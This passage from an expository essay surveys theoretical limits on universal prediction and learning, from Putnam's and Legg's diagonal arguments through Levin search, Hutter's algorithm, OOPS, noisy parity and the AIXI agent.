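*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) gives a related guarantee for the case where the pool includes the true source of the data. If the learner averages over the hypotheses, its expected total error over all future time, measured by a standard distance between the predicted and true probabilities, is at most ln(1/*w*), where *w* is the starting weight of the true source. If the learner follows only the most probable hypothesis at each moment, the limit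 is 21/*w*. For a true source with a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 69 with averaging and about 2.7 × 10³¹ without it. In many cases the second learner does far better than its limit, but for some pools it does not.

Solomonoff proposed putting every computable predictor into the pool. The resulting mixture would learn any computable sequence, with a total error no larger than the length of a program that generates the sequence. To run the mixture, a computer would need a list of all computable predictors. But some programs that look like predictors never finish on certain inputs, and no program can remove all of them while keeping every good one. Solomonoff noted that his mixture was not computable, and a proof published a year earlier had already shown that no other universal predictor could be computable either.

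### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam published the proof in 1963 as a criticism of Rudolf Carnap, who was trying to turn inductive reasoning into a formal method. Putnam argued that such a method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable. He then proved that no method can do both. Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof:

1. Take any computable predictor *p*.
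2. Write a program that runs *p* on the digits so far and then writes the digit that *p* did not predict.
3. Repeat step 2 forever. The resulting sequence is computable, because *p* is, and *p* gets every digit wrong.

Take the rule "predict the commoner symbol so far, and 0 on ties".

| Digits so far | Number of 0s | Number of 1s | Prediction | Next digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
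| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence 101010... defeats this rule, but a one-line program that predicts the opposite of the last symbol learns it immediately. Combining the two rules gives another computable predictor, so the same three steps produce a sequence that defeats it. A programmer can keep adding rules so that the program learns more sequences, but there will always be a sequence that defeats it.

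Predicting with probabilities doesn't help, because the program can write whichever digit *p* considers less likely. Since *p* gave that digit a probability of at most 1/2, *p*'s code length grows by at least one bit per digit. The program that generates the sequence could have predicted every digit with certainty, for a code length of zero. The same construction also proves that Solomonoff's mixture is not computable. If it were, the sequence built against it would be computable too, and some predictor in the pool would predict that sequence perfectly. The mixture's regret relative to that predictor could never exceed a fixed number of bits, but it would also grow by at least one bit per digit, which is a contradiction.

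For each predictor, Putnam's proof constructs one sequence designed to make that predictor fail. It doesn't show how many other sequences the predictor fails on, or give any reason to expect the constructed sequence in practice. A small change to the predictor can change the whole sequence. The proof also applies to every computable predictor, however long its program. If a computer could in principle simulate a human brain, then each human forecaster would also fail on some computable sequence, yet people still learn a great many things.

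### Weakening the requirement of computability

Around 1970, Levin developed a rigorous version of Solomonoff's approach that seemed to avoid the diagonal proof. Each predictor in Levin's pool needs only a program whose estimates of a probability start too low and only rise towards the true value. The program doesn't have to produce the exact value in a finite time. The probabilities of the two possible next digits may also add up to less than the probability of the string so far, because the program that generates the data might stop writing. Under these weaker conditions, a computer can list the whole pool, and the mixture also satisfies them.

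But the conditions apply to the probabilities of whole strings, and a prediction is one such probability divided by another. As a computer improves its estimates of both, their ratio can rise or fall. Sterkenburg uses another diagonal proof to show that no program can approximate the mixture's predictions from below. If one could, we could build a sequence by writing 1s until the program's estimate for another 1 exceeds 1/2, then writing a 0, and repeating these steps forever. The estimate must eventually exceed 1/2 each time, because a sequence that continues with 1s forever is computable and the mixture learns every computable sequence. The result is a computable sequence that the mixture never learns, which is a contradiction.

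A computer can therefore only produce estimates that eventually converge, and nobody can tell how far off the current one is. To get a prediction, someone has to stop the computer. If a computable rule decides when to stop, the computer and the rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's proof applies to it. Computable versions with narrower guarantees exist. *From SLT to AIT*, a forum post on how neural networks generalise, defines a bounded form of induction over programs and derives a weaker error bound for it.

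### How much a learner of a given length can learn

Putnam's proof applies to predictors of any length, but a long predictor might fail only on very complicated sequences. Legg made this idea precise by bounding the complexity of a sequence that defeats a given predictor *p*. The program that generates this sequence consists of *p* plus a few lines that run it and output the opposite of each prediction. If those lines take *c* bits, the sequence has Kolmogorov complexity at most K(*p*) + *c*, so every short predictor fails on some simple sequence.

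Now suppose *p* learns every sequence with a complexity of up to *n*. It cannot learn the sequence that defeats it, so that sequence must have a complexity above *n*. It follows that

K(*p*) > *n* − *c*.

A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must therefore have a complexity of about *n*. A 10-kilobyte program, for instance, has 80,000 bits. If the extra lines take fewer than 20,000 bits, no program of that size can learn every sequence of complexity up to 100,000 bits. Such a program may still learn many sequences that are far more complex, such as those that repeat a block of a million random digits.

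Legg also proves that a predictor only slightly longer than *n* bits is enough. Take *n* = 9, which allows 1,023 programs, and suppose that 400 of them write digits forever. The predictor has the number 400 built in. It runs all 1,023 programs side by side until 400 of them have written enough digits to include the next one, then predicts that digit using one whose output matches the data so far. At first, the 400 it finds may include programs that later stop writing digits. But there are only finitely many of these, so eventually only the 400 endless programs write enough digits. Once the data are also long enough to tell the endless sequences apart, the predictor makes no more mistakes.

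A predictor without the number 400 could not determine when to stop waiting, because no general test can tell a slow program from one that runs forever. For any *n*, this number takes about *n* + 1 bits plus a small overhead. The required complexity is therefore information about which programs run forever, rather than knowledge of language, chess or any other subject, and a learner cannot pick it up from the sequence it is trying to predict. A commenter on the forum essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* describes a similar tradeoff for Solomonoff's predictor, which could store binary digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a random program stops. Each further digit would, on average, halve the total weight of the programs the predictor handles badly.

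Choosing a different short predictor for each sequence does not avoid the limit either. For every *n*, Legg constructs a single sequence that no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn. Each digit is the opposite of what the short predictor with the fewest errors so far predicts. The predictor with the fewest errors therefore makes another one at every step, and since there are only finitely many short predictors, all of them make infinitely many errors.

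### Predictors that nobody can certify

Legg next proves that any consistent system of mathematics that can express the statement "predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*" has a limit *m*. When *n* is above *m*, the system cannot prove any statement of this kind, although infinitely many of them are true.

The argument is by contradiction. For *n* = 1,000,000, a program could go through all possible proofs until it finds one for a statement of this kind, then output the predictor that the statement mentions. The program needs a description of the mathematical system, some code for checking proofs and about 30 bits to specify *n*. If it found a proof, this short program would output a predictor with a complexity of about a million bits. That is impossible, so the search never succeeds. Legg estimates that *m* is around 1,000 for reasonable choices of mathematical system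 and programming language.

Legg concludes that beyond some point, the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental. This follows for predictors that must handle *every* sequence up to a high complexity, but the theorem does not rule out proofs of weaker guarantees. Legg proves a very broad guarantee for a short predictor.

### One short predictor for all fast sequences

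The sequences behind these results take an extraordinarily long time to compute. Legg shows this with a lemma that later accounts of his work often leave out. Suppose some program generates a sequence and, from some point on, always reaches the *n*th symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Then one fixed, short predictor learns the sequence in the limit, and it is the same predictor for all such sequences. After *n* symbols it works as follows:

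1. It runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps.
2. It keeps the programs whose output matches all *n* symbols and continues for at least one more.
3. It predicts the next symbol written by the first program it has kept, taking shorter programs first. If there are none, it predicts 1.

Once *n* is large enough, the program that generates the sequence is always among those kept. Only finitely many programs come before it in the order. Any of them that disagrees with the data drops out permanently, and the rest cause no errors. So after some point, every prediction is correct.

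The time limit is very loose, allowing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or about 10³⁰¹, by the thousandth symbol. The digits of pi, the cellular automata and the output of a pseudorandom generator can all be computed well within it. The lemma also holds with a limit of 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, or any other computable limit, if the predictor gets correspondingly more time. So if no short predictor can learn a sequence, nobody could ever compute that sequence very far.

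The predictor itself is too slow to be practical. For each prediction, it runs about 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each, or about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps in total. The times below are for a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second, roughly the speed of the largest supercomputers.

| Symbols seen | Steps for the next prediction | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 × 10¹² | 4 microseconds |
| 30 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 5 seconds |
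| 40 | 5 × 10²⁴ | 56 days |
| 50 | 5 × 10³⁰ | 160,000 years |

The predictor also cannot consider a 100-bit program until it has seen 100 symbols, and by then each prediction takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. The lemma therefore establishes a very broad limit claim for a short learner but does not support a working claim.

It is also consistent with Putnam's proof. A program that defeats this predictor has to run it for every symbol. That takes about 2²ⁿ⁺² steps, so the resulting sequence is too slow to compute for the lemma to cover it. A predictor with a larger time limit could learn that sequence, but a sequence that takes even longer to compute would defeat the new predictor.

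However, the sequence that defeats a fast learner can also be generated quickly. If the learner takes a millisecond per prediction, that sequence takes barely more than a millisecond per symbol. Legg remarks that his theorems carry over to measures of complexity that include computing time, because reversing one digit takes almost no time. Suppose a predictor takes at most *T* steps per prediction and learns every sequence that a program of up to *n* bits can generate in slightly more than *T* steps per symbol. The sequence that defeats it stays within this time limit, so the program for that sequence must be longer than *n* bits, and the predictor must therefore be about *n* bits long. A short predictor can learn all fast sequences only if it is slower than the sequences it predicts.

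Legg therefore thinks that a useful theory would have to limit the resources of both the predictor and the program that generates the data. It might also have to consider how quickly the predictor learns. If only the generating program has a time or memory limit, the short predictor in the lemma solves the problem. Limiting both is what he calls "a much more difficult analysis problem", and every practical learner works under both limits.

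### Must capable AI be complex?

Legg concludes that very powerful computable predictors must be complex. He extends this to agents that learn from reward, since they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. Legg and colleagues later wrote that there is "no hope" of people building a learner that can learn any computable data. Taken literally, this is correct, because "any computable data" includes sequences that take longer to compute than the universe will last. But their paper restates the negative theorems without the lemma, so readers can't tell from it how exotic the hard sequences are.

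Writers on AI forums often draw stronger conclusions from Legg's theorem. Some cite it as proof that AI must become more complex, and harder to interpret, as it becomes more capable. Others take it to mean that only an equally complex learner can predict a complex sequence. The tiny predictor for repeating blocks is enough to show that the second reading is wrong, even without the lemma.

The first reading applies a theorem about *all* sequences up to some complexity to the tasks people want AI to do. In Legg's original theorem, the extra length lets a program predict sequences that are practically impossible to compute. Translation, chess and weather forecasting don't seem to require this. If a computer could simulate the processes behind such tasks within the lemma's enormous time bound, one short predictor could learn them all in the limit. Legg's theorem therefore doesn't show that a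 capable AI needs a long program.

The version with a time limit is more relevant to real systems. It shows that a learner that is both short and fast must fail on some sequences generated by programs that are also short and fast. But each of the programs in the proof contains a copy of the learner, and the proof gives no reason to think that useful tasks resemble them. Secure pseudorandom generators, if they exist, are a more natural example, and practical learners can't predict their output, whether the learners are short or long. Limited computing time may still make learned models large, as it apparently did with rule 54, but the evidence for that comes from experiments on one kind of task, not from Legg's theorem.

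In *Paradigms for computation*, Wyeth (2025) thinks Legg's result essentially rules out a simple, general learner that performs well *online*, meaning that it learns while it is already doing its job. But he sees a flaw in applying the result to large language models, which are very complicated by the time people use them because they have been trained on a huge amount of text. To defeat such a model, a program would need a copy of its weights or of everything that went into its training.

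Wyeth supports this with a simple construction. A short program can treat the first part of its input as the code of another learner, which can be arbitrarily complex, and run that learner on the rest. A program given only the short code cannot compute what the second learner will predict, so it cannot generate the sequence that defeats that learner. In his earlier essay, *Glass box learners want to be black box*, he concludes that a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is probably possible, but that it would become very complicated as it learned.

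A trained network that contains 125 megabytes of information has a limit of about a billion bits, compared with roughly 80,000 bits for a 10-kilobyte learner. A higher limit doesn't guarantee better prediction, since a program that contains a billion random bits is just as complex and may predict nothing. To predict all sequences up to a high complexity, a model would need information about which programs run forever, and ordinary training text contains very little of that.

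The original theorem still applies to the short learner if its training text and all later data are treated as one sequence. Some computable sequence would defeat the learner from the first symbol, but that sequence would not be text that anyone had written. Wyeth's argument therefore depends on the training data being useful, and the theorem cannot show whether it is.

### Sterkenburg's case against universal prediction

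Sterkenburg concludes that no universal prediction method exists and that every computable learner needs a restrictive inductive bias, meaning one that leads to success in some situations and failure in others. His argument starts from two possible meanings of "universal".

A universal method could be one that succeeds on all data from computable sources, but this assumes that nature produces only such data, which is hard to check. It could instead be one that does about as well as any method people could use. This assumes only that people are limited to computable methods, which is much more plausible. Solomonoff's mixture over all computable predictors meets this second standard, because its regret relative to each of them has a fixed limit. But the mixture is not computable, so people could not use it. Defenders of Levin's version could call it the best compromise between power and computability.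 Sterkenburg replies that a method that is only nearly computable still fails if computability is required, and that otherwise the plain mixture is simpler and serves just as well.

He also doubts that the theory justifies a preference for simple explanations. The mixture is reliable because every predictor in the pool has some positive weight. Changing the weights changes the size of the regret bound, but a bound exists for any positive weights, even ones that do not favour short programs. The probabilities also depend on the choice of programming language, since for any given sequence, two universal computers can assign probabilities that differ by an arbitrarily large factor.

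This is a problem for Lattimore and Hutter, who call the preference for simplicity universal because it doesn't favour one kind of structured problem over another. They expect the language-dependent constants to be around 100 to 500 bits for natural choices of language. If so, the choice matters little with a million examples but a great deal with a few hundred. Someone who wants to learn from little data therefore has to defend a particular notion of simplicity, which the theorems do not provide.

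Sterkenburg advises working out which assumptions a learner makes and which data they suit. He is right that a computable learner needs a restrictive bias, but that bias can still be extremely broad. The short predictor in Legg's lemma has such a bias, yet it fails only on sequences that take longer to compute than the lemma's time limit. So the need for a bias doesn't imply that each field needs its own learner.

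Franz's and Clune's proposals are both compatible with these theorems, but for different reasons. Franz asked only for success below a complexity threshold, which a short program can achieve, however slowly, by trying every candidate within a time limit. Clune aims for AI about as capable as people, who do not learn every computable sequence either.

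## What do the algorithms that are guaranteed to learn everything cost to run?

Universal search tries all programs until one works. Leonid Levin, who also devised the measure Kt, introduced the method in 1973 and gave a limit on how long it takes. Later researchers built several algorithms on his idea, most of which remove one computational overhead but add another.

### Levin's universal search

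Levin's search works on problems whose solutions are quick to check. It takes some effort to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but a single multiplication confirms the answer 83 × 97. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, presents the search as a short loop. If shorter programs get more time, it runs as follows:

1. Set a budget of *T* = 1 step.
2. Run every program for up to *T* × 2^(−*ℓ*) steps, where *ℓ* is its length in bits. This includes the time for checking its output.
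3. If an output passes the check, stop.
4. Otherwise double *T* and go back to step 2.

Together, the programs never exceed the budget as long as no program is the beginning of another. In that case, 2^(−*ℓ*) is the probability of writing a particular program by tossing a coin for each bit, and these probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

Suppose a program of *ℓ* bits solves the problem in *t* steps, including the check. It finishes in the first round in which *T* is at least 2^*ℓ* × *t*. Because *T* doubles, that round costs less than twice this amount, and all the earlier rounds together cost less than the last one. The total is therefore below 4 × 2^*ℓ* × *t*. Running all the programs side by side, each with a fixed share of the computer's time, removes the factor of 4. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound for this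 version:

total time ≤ 2^*ℓ* × *t*.

Nobody has to know the solver, its length or its speed in advance. The bound also holds for every solver at once, so a long, fast program and a short, slow one both limit the total. And the factor 2^*ℓ* stays the same however large the problem is, which is why theorists call the search optimal "up to a constant". For a solver that takes one microsecond, the constant has these effects:

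| Length of the solver | Longest possible search |
|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 37,000 years |
| 100 bits | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

A computer a thousand times faster would reach solvers only ten bits longer. Microgpt's code takes up about 80,000 bits.

Hutter gives an even more extreme example of a huge constant factor. An algorithm called SIMPLE spends every second step on the first program in a list, every second remaining step on the next program, and so on. The program in position *k* needs about 2^*k* × *t* steps. SIMPLE is slower than Levin's search by at most a constant factor, although it looks far worse because a 40-bit program can be a trillion places down the list. The bound holds because Levin's search is itself a program on the list, so SIMPLE runs it too. The constant is 2 to the power of its position.

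### Hutter's algorithm and its additive constant

Hutter, whose ideal agent Franz relied on, found a way to avoid multiplying the running time by 2^*ℓ*. His algorithm needs a formal specification of the problem, which can be a slow program that solves it. It then runs three processes at once:

- One process, with 10% of the computer's time, goes through all possible proofs. When a proof shows that some program always gives the specified result within a stated time limit, the process adds the program and its limit to a list.
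- Another process, also with 10%, calculates what these time limits are for the current input.
- The last process, with 80%, runs the program with the lowest limit found so far. It allows 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until the program finishes.

For any program that provably solves the problem within a time limit *t*(*x*) on input *x*, the total time is at most

5*t*(*x*) + *d* × (time to calculate *t*(*x*)) + *c*.

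The 5 comes from the last process, because doubling the number of steps increases the running time by at most a factor of 4, and 4/0.8 = 5. The search for the program now adds a fixed number of steps, *c*, instead of multiplying the running time. But *c* is more than 2^*L*, where *L* is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 10,000 bits, which is about a page of text, *c* is more than 10³⁰⁰⁰ steps.

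Hutter's example is multiplying two *n* × *n* tables of numbers, which takes about 2*n*³ steps by the school method. Given that method as the specification, his algorithm would eventually match any provably faster one to within a factor of 5, even one that nobody had discovered. In 2002 he could not rule out a method that takes about *n*² log *n* steps. OpenAI has since proved that the best possible exponent is 2.25, as Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports. On large enough tables, then, Hutter's algorithm has been faster than every method in use ever since he published it, but no table that large could exist.

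The algorithm also needs a precise specification of the problem, and Hutter writes that for poorly specified problems his theorem "does not help at all". Most learning problems are poorly specified. Nobody can formally specify which photographs show a cat, so people collect examples instead.

### OOPS and the Tower of Hanoi

Levin's and Hutter's algorithms start from scratch on every problem. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* (2002) describes a search, OOPS, that works through a series of tasks and permanently stores the programs that succeed. New programs can call or copy the stored ones. They can also redirect the search while it is running by changing the probabilities of the instructions that follow them. OOPS spends half its time testing extensions of the latest successful program on the new task only, and the other half testing fresh programs, which must solve all the tasks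 so far.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2^*n* − 1 moves, or more than a billion for 30 disks. Planning programs that searched through sequences of moves tended to fail beyond 15 disks. But a few lines of code can generate all the moves. The code moves the top *n* − 1 disks aside, moves the largest disk, then moves the others on top of it, using the same procedure for the smaller stacks.

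In a week, OOPS could not solve the Tower of Hanoi for more than three disks. Schmidhuber then trained it on an easier task first, writing *n* 1s followed by *n* 2s. For the first five values of *n*, OOPS kept adding instructions to its old code, which became long and clumsy. At *n* = 6 it found a five-instruction program that calls itself and works for every *n*. This took about a third of a day. Within another three days it found a ten-instruction program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. The whole run took four days and tested 94 billion beginnings of programs.

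The new program's first three instructions raise the probabilities of the instructions in the old program, including those for defining a procedure that calls itself. This made the complete solution about 2,000 times as probable, although the new program does not use the old one to move disks. Schmidhuber estimates that the search ran roughly 1,000 times faster as a result and would otherwise have taken several years.

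The experiment also shows how much the search time depends on the designer's choices. Schmidhuber supplied 73 instructions, including one that moves a disk and two that swap the roles of pegs, and he raised the probabilities of some of them by hand. He calculates that with only the seven instructions needed for the solution, the search could have solved the ten-disk puzzle in under an hour, without solving an easier task first. Cutting the list from 73 to 7 would have made that seven-instruction sequence 13 million times as probable, a far larger gain than learning gave.

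OOPS does not invent easier tasks for itself, and a badly chosen series of tasks can take longer than the final task alone. Better hardware would not let it solve a task that needs a long new program. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limit of speed, might find a new 200-bit program in a minute but would fail to find a 300-bit one for centuries.

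### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* starts with any strategy for solving problems and, while following it, searches for proofs about its own code. Its axioms describe the hardware, the resources each instruction uses, its goal, the known properties of its surroundings and its initial software. It may rewrite any of this software, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that switching now is worth more than continuing to search for a better rewrite.

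This condition rules out changes that the axioms show to be harmful or premature. But it sets no deadline for finding a useful proof, and until the machine finds one, it performs no better than its initial strategy. Many helpful changes may have no proof, because their value depends on facts about the world that the axioms leave out. Schmidhuber reports experiments with OOPS in the same overview, but none with the Gödel machine.

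### A learner with the best possible learning rate

Most learning problems have neither a quick check nor a formal specification. No program can confirm that a rule will label next year's photographs correctly, but a learner can estimate the rule's accuracy by testing it on examples it has set aside. Nakkiran (2021), in *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws*, uses such tests to build a universal learner. Given *n* examples, it takes the first log *n* programs from a list of all programs, trains each on 99% of the data within a time limit, tests the results on the remaining 1%, and keeps the best.

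Let *G*(*n*) be the average error of any other learner that obeys the same time limit. For large enough *n*, the error of Nakkiran's learner is at most

*G*(0.99*n*) + 15√(log log *n* / *n*).

If the other learner's error shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−*α*), with *α* below 1/2, Nakkiran's learner improves at the same rate. This holds for every source of data and every other learner, including those not yet invented. Nakkiran's learner runs only slightly longer than the time limit, because log *n* is small.

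The cost is in the data. To reach the program in position *k*, the learner needs about e^*k* examples, and *k* itself grows exponentially with the program's length. With 10⁸⁰ examples, roughly one for each atom in the observable universe, it would try fewer than 300 programs, none of them longer than 8 bits. (Legg's predictor for fast sequences also delays longer programs, but only until the data are as long as the program.)

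Nakkiran calls the learner impractical and uses it to clear up a misunderstanding about the no-free-lunch theorems. On any fixed source of data, the learner eventually does as well as each rival if it gets enough examples, although for any fixed number of examples there is some source on which it fails. Knowing that a learner has the "optimal rate" is not enough to predict how it will perform on a dataset that someone could collect.

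### How much time past data can save

Ray Solomonoff pointed out in the 1980s that experience can reduce the factor 2^*ℓ*. If many past solutions contain the same piece of code, the searcher can give that piece a short name, which shortens every program that uses it. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) calculate how much this can shorten the search. Their theory also covers language models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

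Such a model makes random choices, so Achille and Soatto define its running time as the length of a successful run divided by the probability of that run. For instance, guessing the first 10 bits of an answer makes the remaining search 1,024 times shorter but success 1,024 times less likely, so the running time correctly stays the same.

Let *h* be the run that solves a task in *T* steps, and *ℓ*(*h*) the number of bits needed to specify it, which is the base-2 logarithm of 1 over its probability. Finding it takes about 2^*ℓ*(*h*) × *T* steps. After the searcher has learned from data *D*, the number of bits drops to *ℓ*(*h*|*D*). Dividing one search time by the other gives

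speed-up = 2^(*ℓ*(*h*) − *ℓ*(*h*|*D*)).

Each bit of information that the training data share with the solution halves the search time. If a one-microsecond solution takes 70 bits to specify before training and 40 bits after, the 30 shared bits make the search about a billion times faster, so it takes 13 days instead of 37 million years. In the Tower of Hanoi experiment, the earlier task saved about 11 bits.

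Achille and Soatto also prove a limit on these savings. If past and future tasks come independently from the same source, the data can save at most as many bits as it takes to describe that source. A simple source therefore leaves little to learn. In the extreme case where random short programs generate all the solutions, the source has a very short description, and past solutions almost never help with the next one. Learning helps most in a world where a large stock of facts and methods keeps recurring. Human text seems to come from such a world, since the information that two long passages share keeps growing with their length. The same reasoning supports a large learned model, which can store many shortcuts even if the learner that acquired them is short.

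Achille and Soatto warn that a system with unlimited computing can solve tasks without learning anything. Suppose an untrained search needs 2⁵⁰ steps to solve a task. A system limited to 2²⁰ steps has to learn 30 bits to succeed, and one limited to 2⁴⁰ has to learn only 10. With 2⁵⁰ steps, it doesn't have to learn anything, and Achille and Soatto call such systems savants. For example, a chess program with unlimited time could find the best move by examining every continuation. Higher scores on larger computers can therefore reflect more searching rather than more learning, so Achille and Soatto recommend measuring success per unit of time or computing. The warning applies only to tasks whose answers can be checked, because brute-force search is useless without a way to recognise the right answer.

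We can therefore test any proposal for a general learner by asking what shortens its search. If the tasks need 10,000-bit solvers and the available compute allows a search over only 60 bits, the other 9,940 have to come from somewhere else. They can come from stored solutions, as in OOPS, or from instructions that a designer has chosen well. Without an identified source, a proposal has only the guarantee of universal search.

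Another possible source is feedback on partial solutions, which Franz and colleagues rely on when they search for a description one piece at a time. This works only if each correct piece brings a visible improvement by itself, like a combination lock dial that clicks at the right digit.

### Noisy parity, a problem without clicks

In a *parity* problem, each example is a string of, say, 100 random binary digits. The label is 1 if a secret set of positions in the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The learner has to find the secret positions.

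With correct labels this is easy, because each example is an equation and a computer can solve slightly more than 100 of them by ordinary algebra in about a million steps. *Noisy parity* adds errors, for example by reversing a random 10% of the labels. The algebra then fails, because it adds equations together and the errors accumulate. A few hundred examples still determine the answer, since the correct set of positions agrees with about 90% of the labels and every other set with about half. But finding the correct set by trying them all would mean checking 2¹⁰⁰ sets.

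A nearly correct guess scores no better than a random one, so its score doesn't show that it is close. For example, a guess that includes all the secret positions and one extra gives the wrong parity whenever the extra digit is 1, which is half the time. Around 2000, Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a method somewhat faster than trying every set of positions, but its running time still grows almost exponentially with the number of digits.

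Noisy parity also exposes a gap in Achille and Soatto's formula. The few hundred examples contain all 100 bits of the answer, so in principle they allow a speed-up of 2¹⁰⁰. The formula leaves out the computation needed to extract those bits from the data, which is the whole difficulty here. Yet for each secret set, there is a short, fast program that gives every correct label, and somebody who knew the set could write it in a minute.

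Part of this difficulty is provable in the *statistical query* model, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993. The learner can only ask for averages, such as how often the first digit and the label are both 1, and never sees single examples. Each answer may be off by a small amount *τ*. Many practical methods fit this description at least roughly, because they use averages over many examples to adjust what they have learned.

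For parity, these averages carry almost no information. On random strings, any two different secret sets give uncorrelated labels, so for any query, at most 1/*τ*² possible sets would give an answer more than *τ* away from the default. If *τ* is 1/1,000, which is about the accuracy of an average over a million examples, each query can rule out at most a million sets. Finding one set among 2¹⁰⁰ can then take about 10²⁴ queries.

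This limit holds even when all the labels are correct. The algebraic method avoids it by combining individual examples instead of averaging them. So the theorem proves that one broad family of learners cannot solve parity efficiently, however long their code is, but not that every learner fails on noisy parity. A proof of that would also show that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have quickly checkable solutions that no fast algorithm can always find. Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question in November 2026.

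### How the results of 2026 affect assumed limits

Researchers therefore assume that noisy parity is hard, just as they assume that pseudorandom generators are secure. They accept such assumptions mainly because many people have tried and failed to find a fast algorithm. In 2026, AI systems refuted one well-known assumption of this kind, weakened another and proved a third.

The refuted one is the *exponential-time hypothesis*, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for *n* variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* > 0. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that OpenAI proved it false in October with an algorithm whose running time has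 an exponent that grows as *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*).

The improvement is tiny at any practical size. With base-2 logarithms and the unknown constant ignored, the exponent is about 0.97*n* for a million variables and 0.66*n* for 10³⁰. Impagliazzo said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) that he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field. But hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, and any proof that a learning problem is hard "assuming the exponential-time hypothesis" now depends on a false assumption. Such a proof no longer shows that the problem is hard, although the problem may still be hard because the new algorithm is far from fast.

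The lattice result is closer to learning. *Learning with errors* is a relative of noisy parity in which the labels are remainders after division by a number larger than 2, with small errors added. Some new encryption standards depend on versions with extra structure. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that these structured versions no longer count as hard for quantum computers, because one of Anthropic's models found a quantum algorithm whose running time grows much more slowly than exponentially. Anthropic says, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, that the algorithm beats older methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. The result doesn't give ordinary computers a fast way to learn noisy parity, which lacks the extra structure. But it makes the absence of a known fast algorithm weaker evidence that a problem is hard, since AI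 can now find algorithms that human researchers had missed.

The third result is a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. OpenAI and Anthropic proved it independently in November. It implies that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can calculate the permanent, a formula that looks almost the same as the determinant, which is easy to calculate. Root.cz notes that the proof does not settle P versus NP. The result also concerns exact calculation rather than learning from examples. The statistical-query limit on parity needs no unproved assumption, so none of these results affects it.

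## What happened when the ideal universal agent was scaled down and built?

Universal search needs a way to check answers. Hutter also designed AIXI, the ideal agent that Franz relied on, for situations where an agent has to learn by acting what its surroundings are like and which actions bring rewards. No computer can run AIXI, but in 2010 Hutter and several colleagues built a reduced version and tested it on mazes and games.

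### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step, an agent takes an action *a* and then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give AIXI's choice at step *t* as

arg max{*a*ₜ} Σ{*o*ₜ*r*ₜ} … max{*a*ₜ₊ₘ} Σ{*o*ₜ₊ₘ*r*ₜ₊ₘ} (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₘ) Σ{*q*} 2^(−|*q*|).

Each max or Σ ranges over the symbols in the braces after it. The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

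- Σ{*q*} 2^(−|*q*|) adds up the weights of all programs *q* that, given the agent's actions, output everything it has seen so far followed by one particular future. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. This is Solomonoff's mixture, extended to programs that respond to actions.
- (*r*ₜ + … + *r*ₜ₊ₘ) is the total reward in that future, up to *m* steps ahead.
- Each Σ{*or*} averages over what the agent might see next, and each max picks the best action in light of what it will have seen by then.
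- arg max{*a*ₜ} returns the first action of the best plan.

Suppose an agent with two levers looks ten steps ahead, and only two programs fit what it has seen. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5 per pull. In the first program, which is 3 bits long, the right lever gives a reward of 1 per pull. In the second, which is 2 bits long, pulling the right lever breaks the machine, which never gives a reward again.

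| Plan | Reward if the right lever pays (weight 1/8) | Reward if it breaks the machine (weight 1/4) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left ten times | 5 | 5 | 1.875 |
| Right ten times | 10 | 0 | 1.25 |

AIXI pulls the left lever, and no mixed plan scores higher. But it learns nothing about the right lever by pulling the left one. If it keeps planning ten steps ahead, it will pull left forever, even if the right lever would have given twice the reward.

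The weighted total is a miniature of the *Legg-Hutter intelligence measure*, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ{ν} 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν),

where V(π, ν) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment ν, and the sum covers all computable environments. AIXI has the highest possible score because it maximises exactly this average. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain, AIXI is optimal only in this sense. In any single environment, another agent may earn more.

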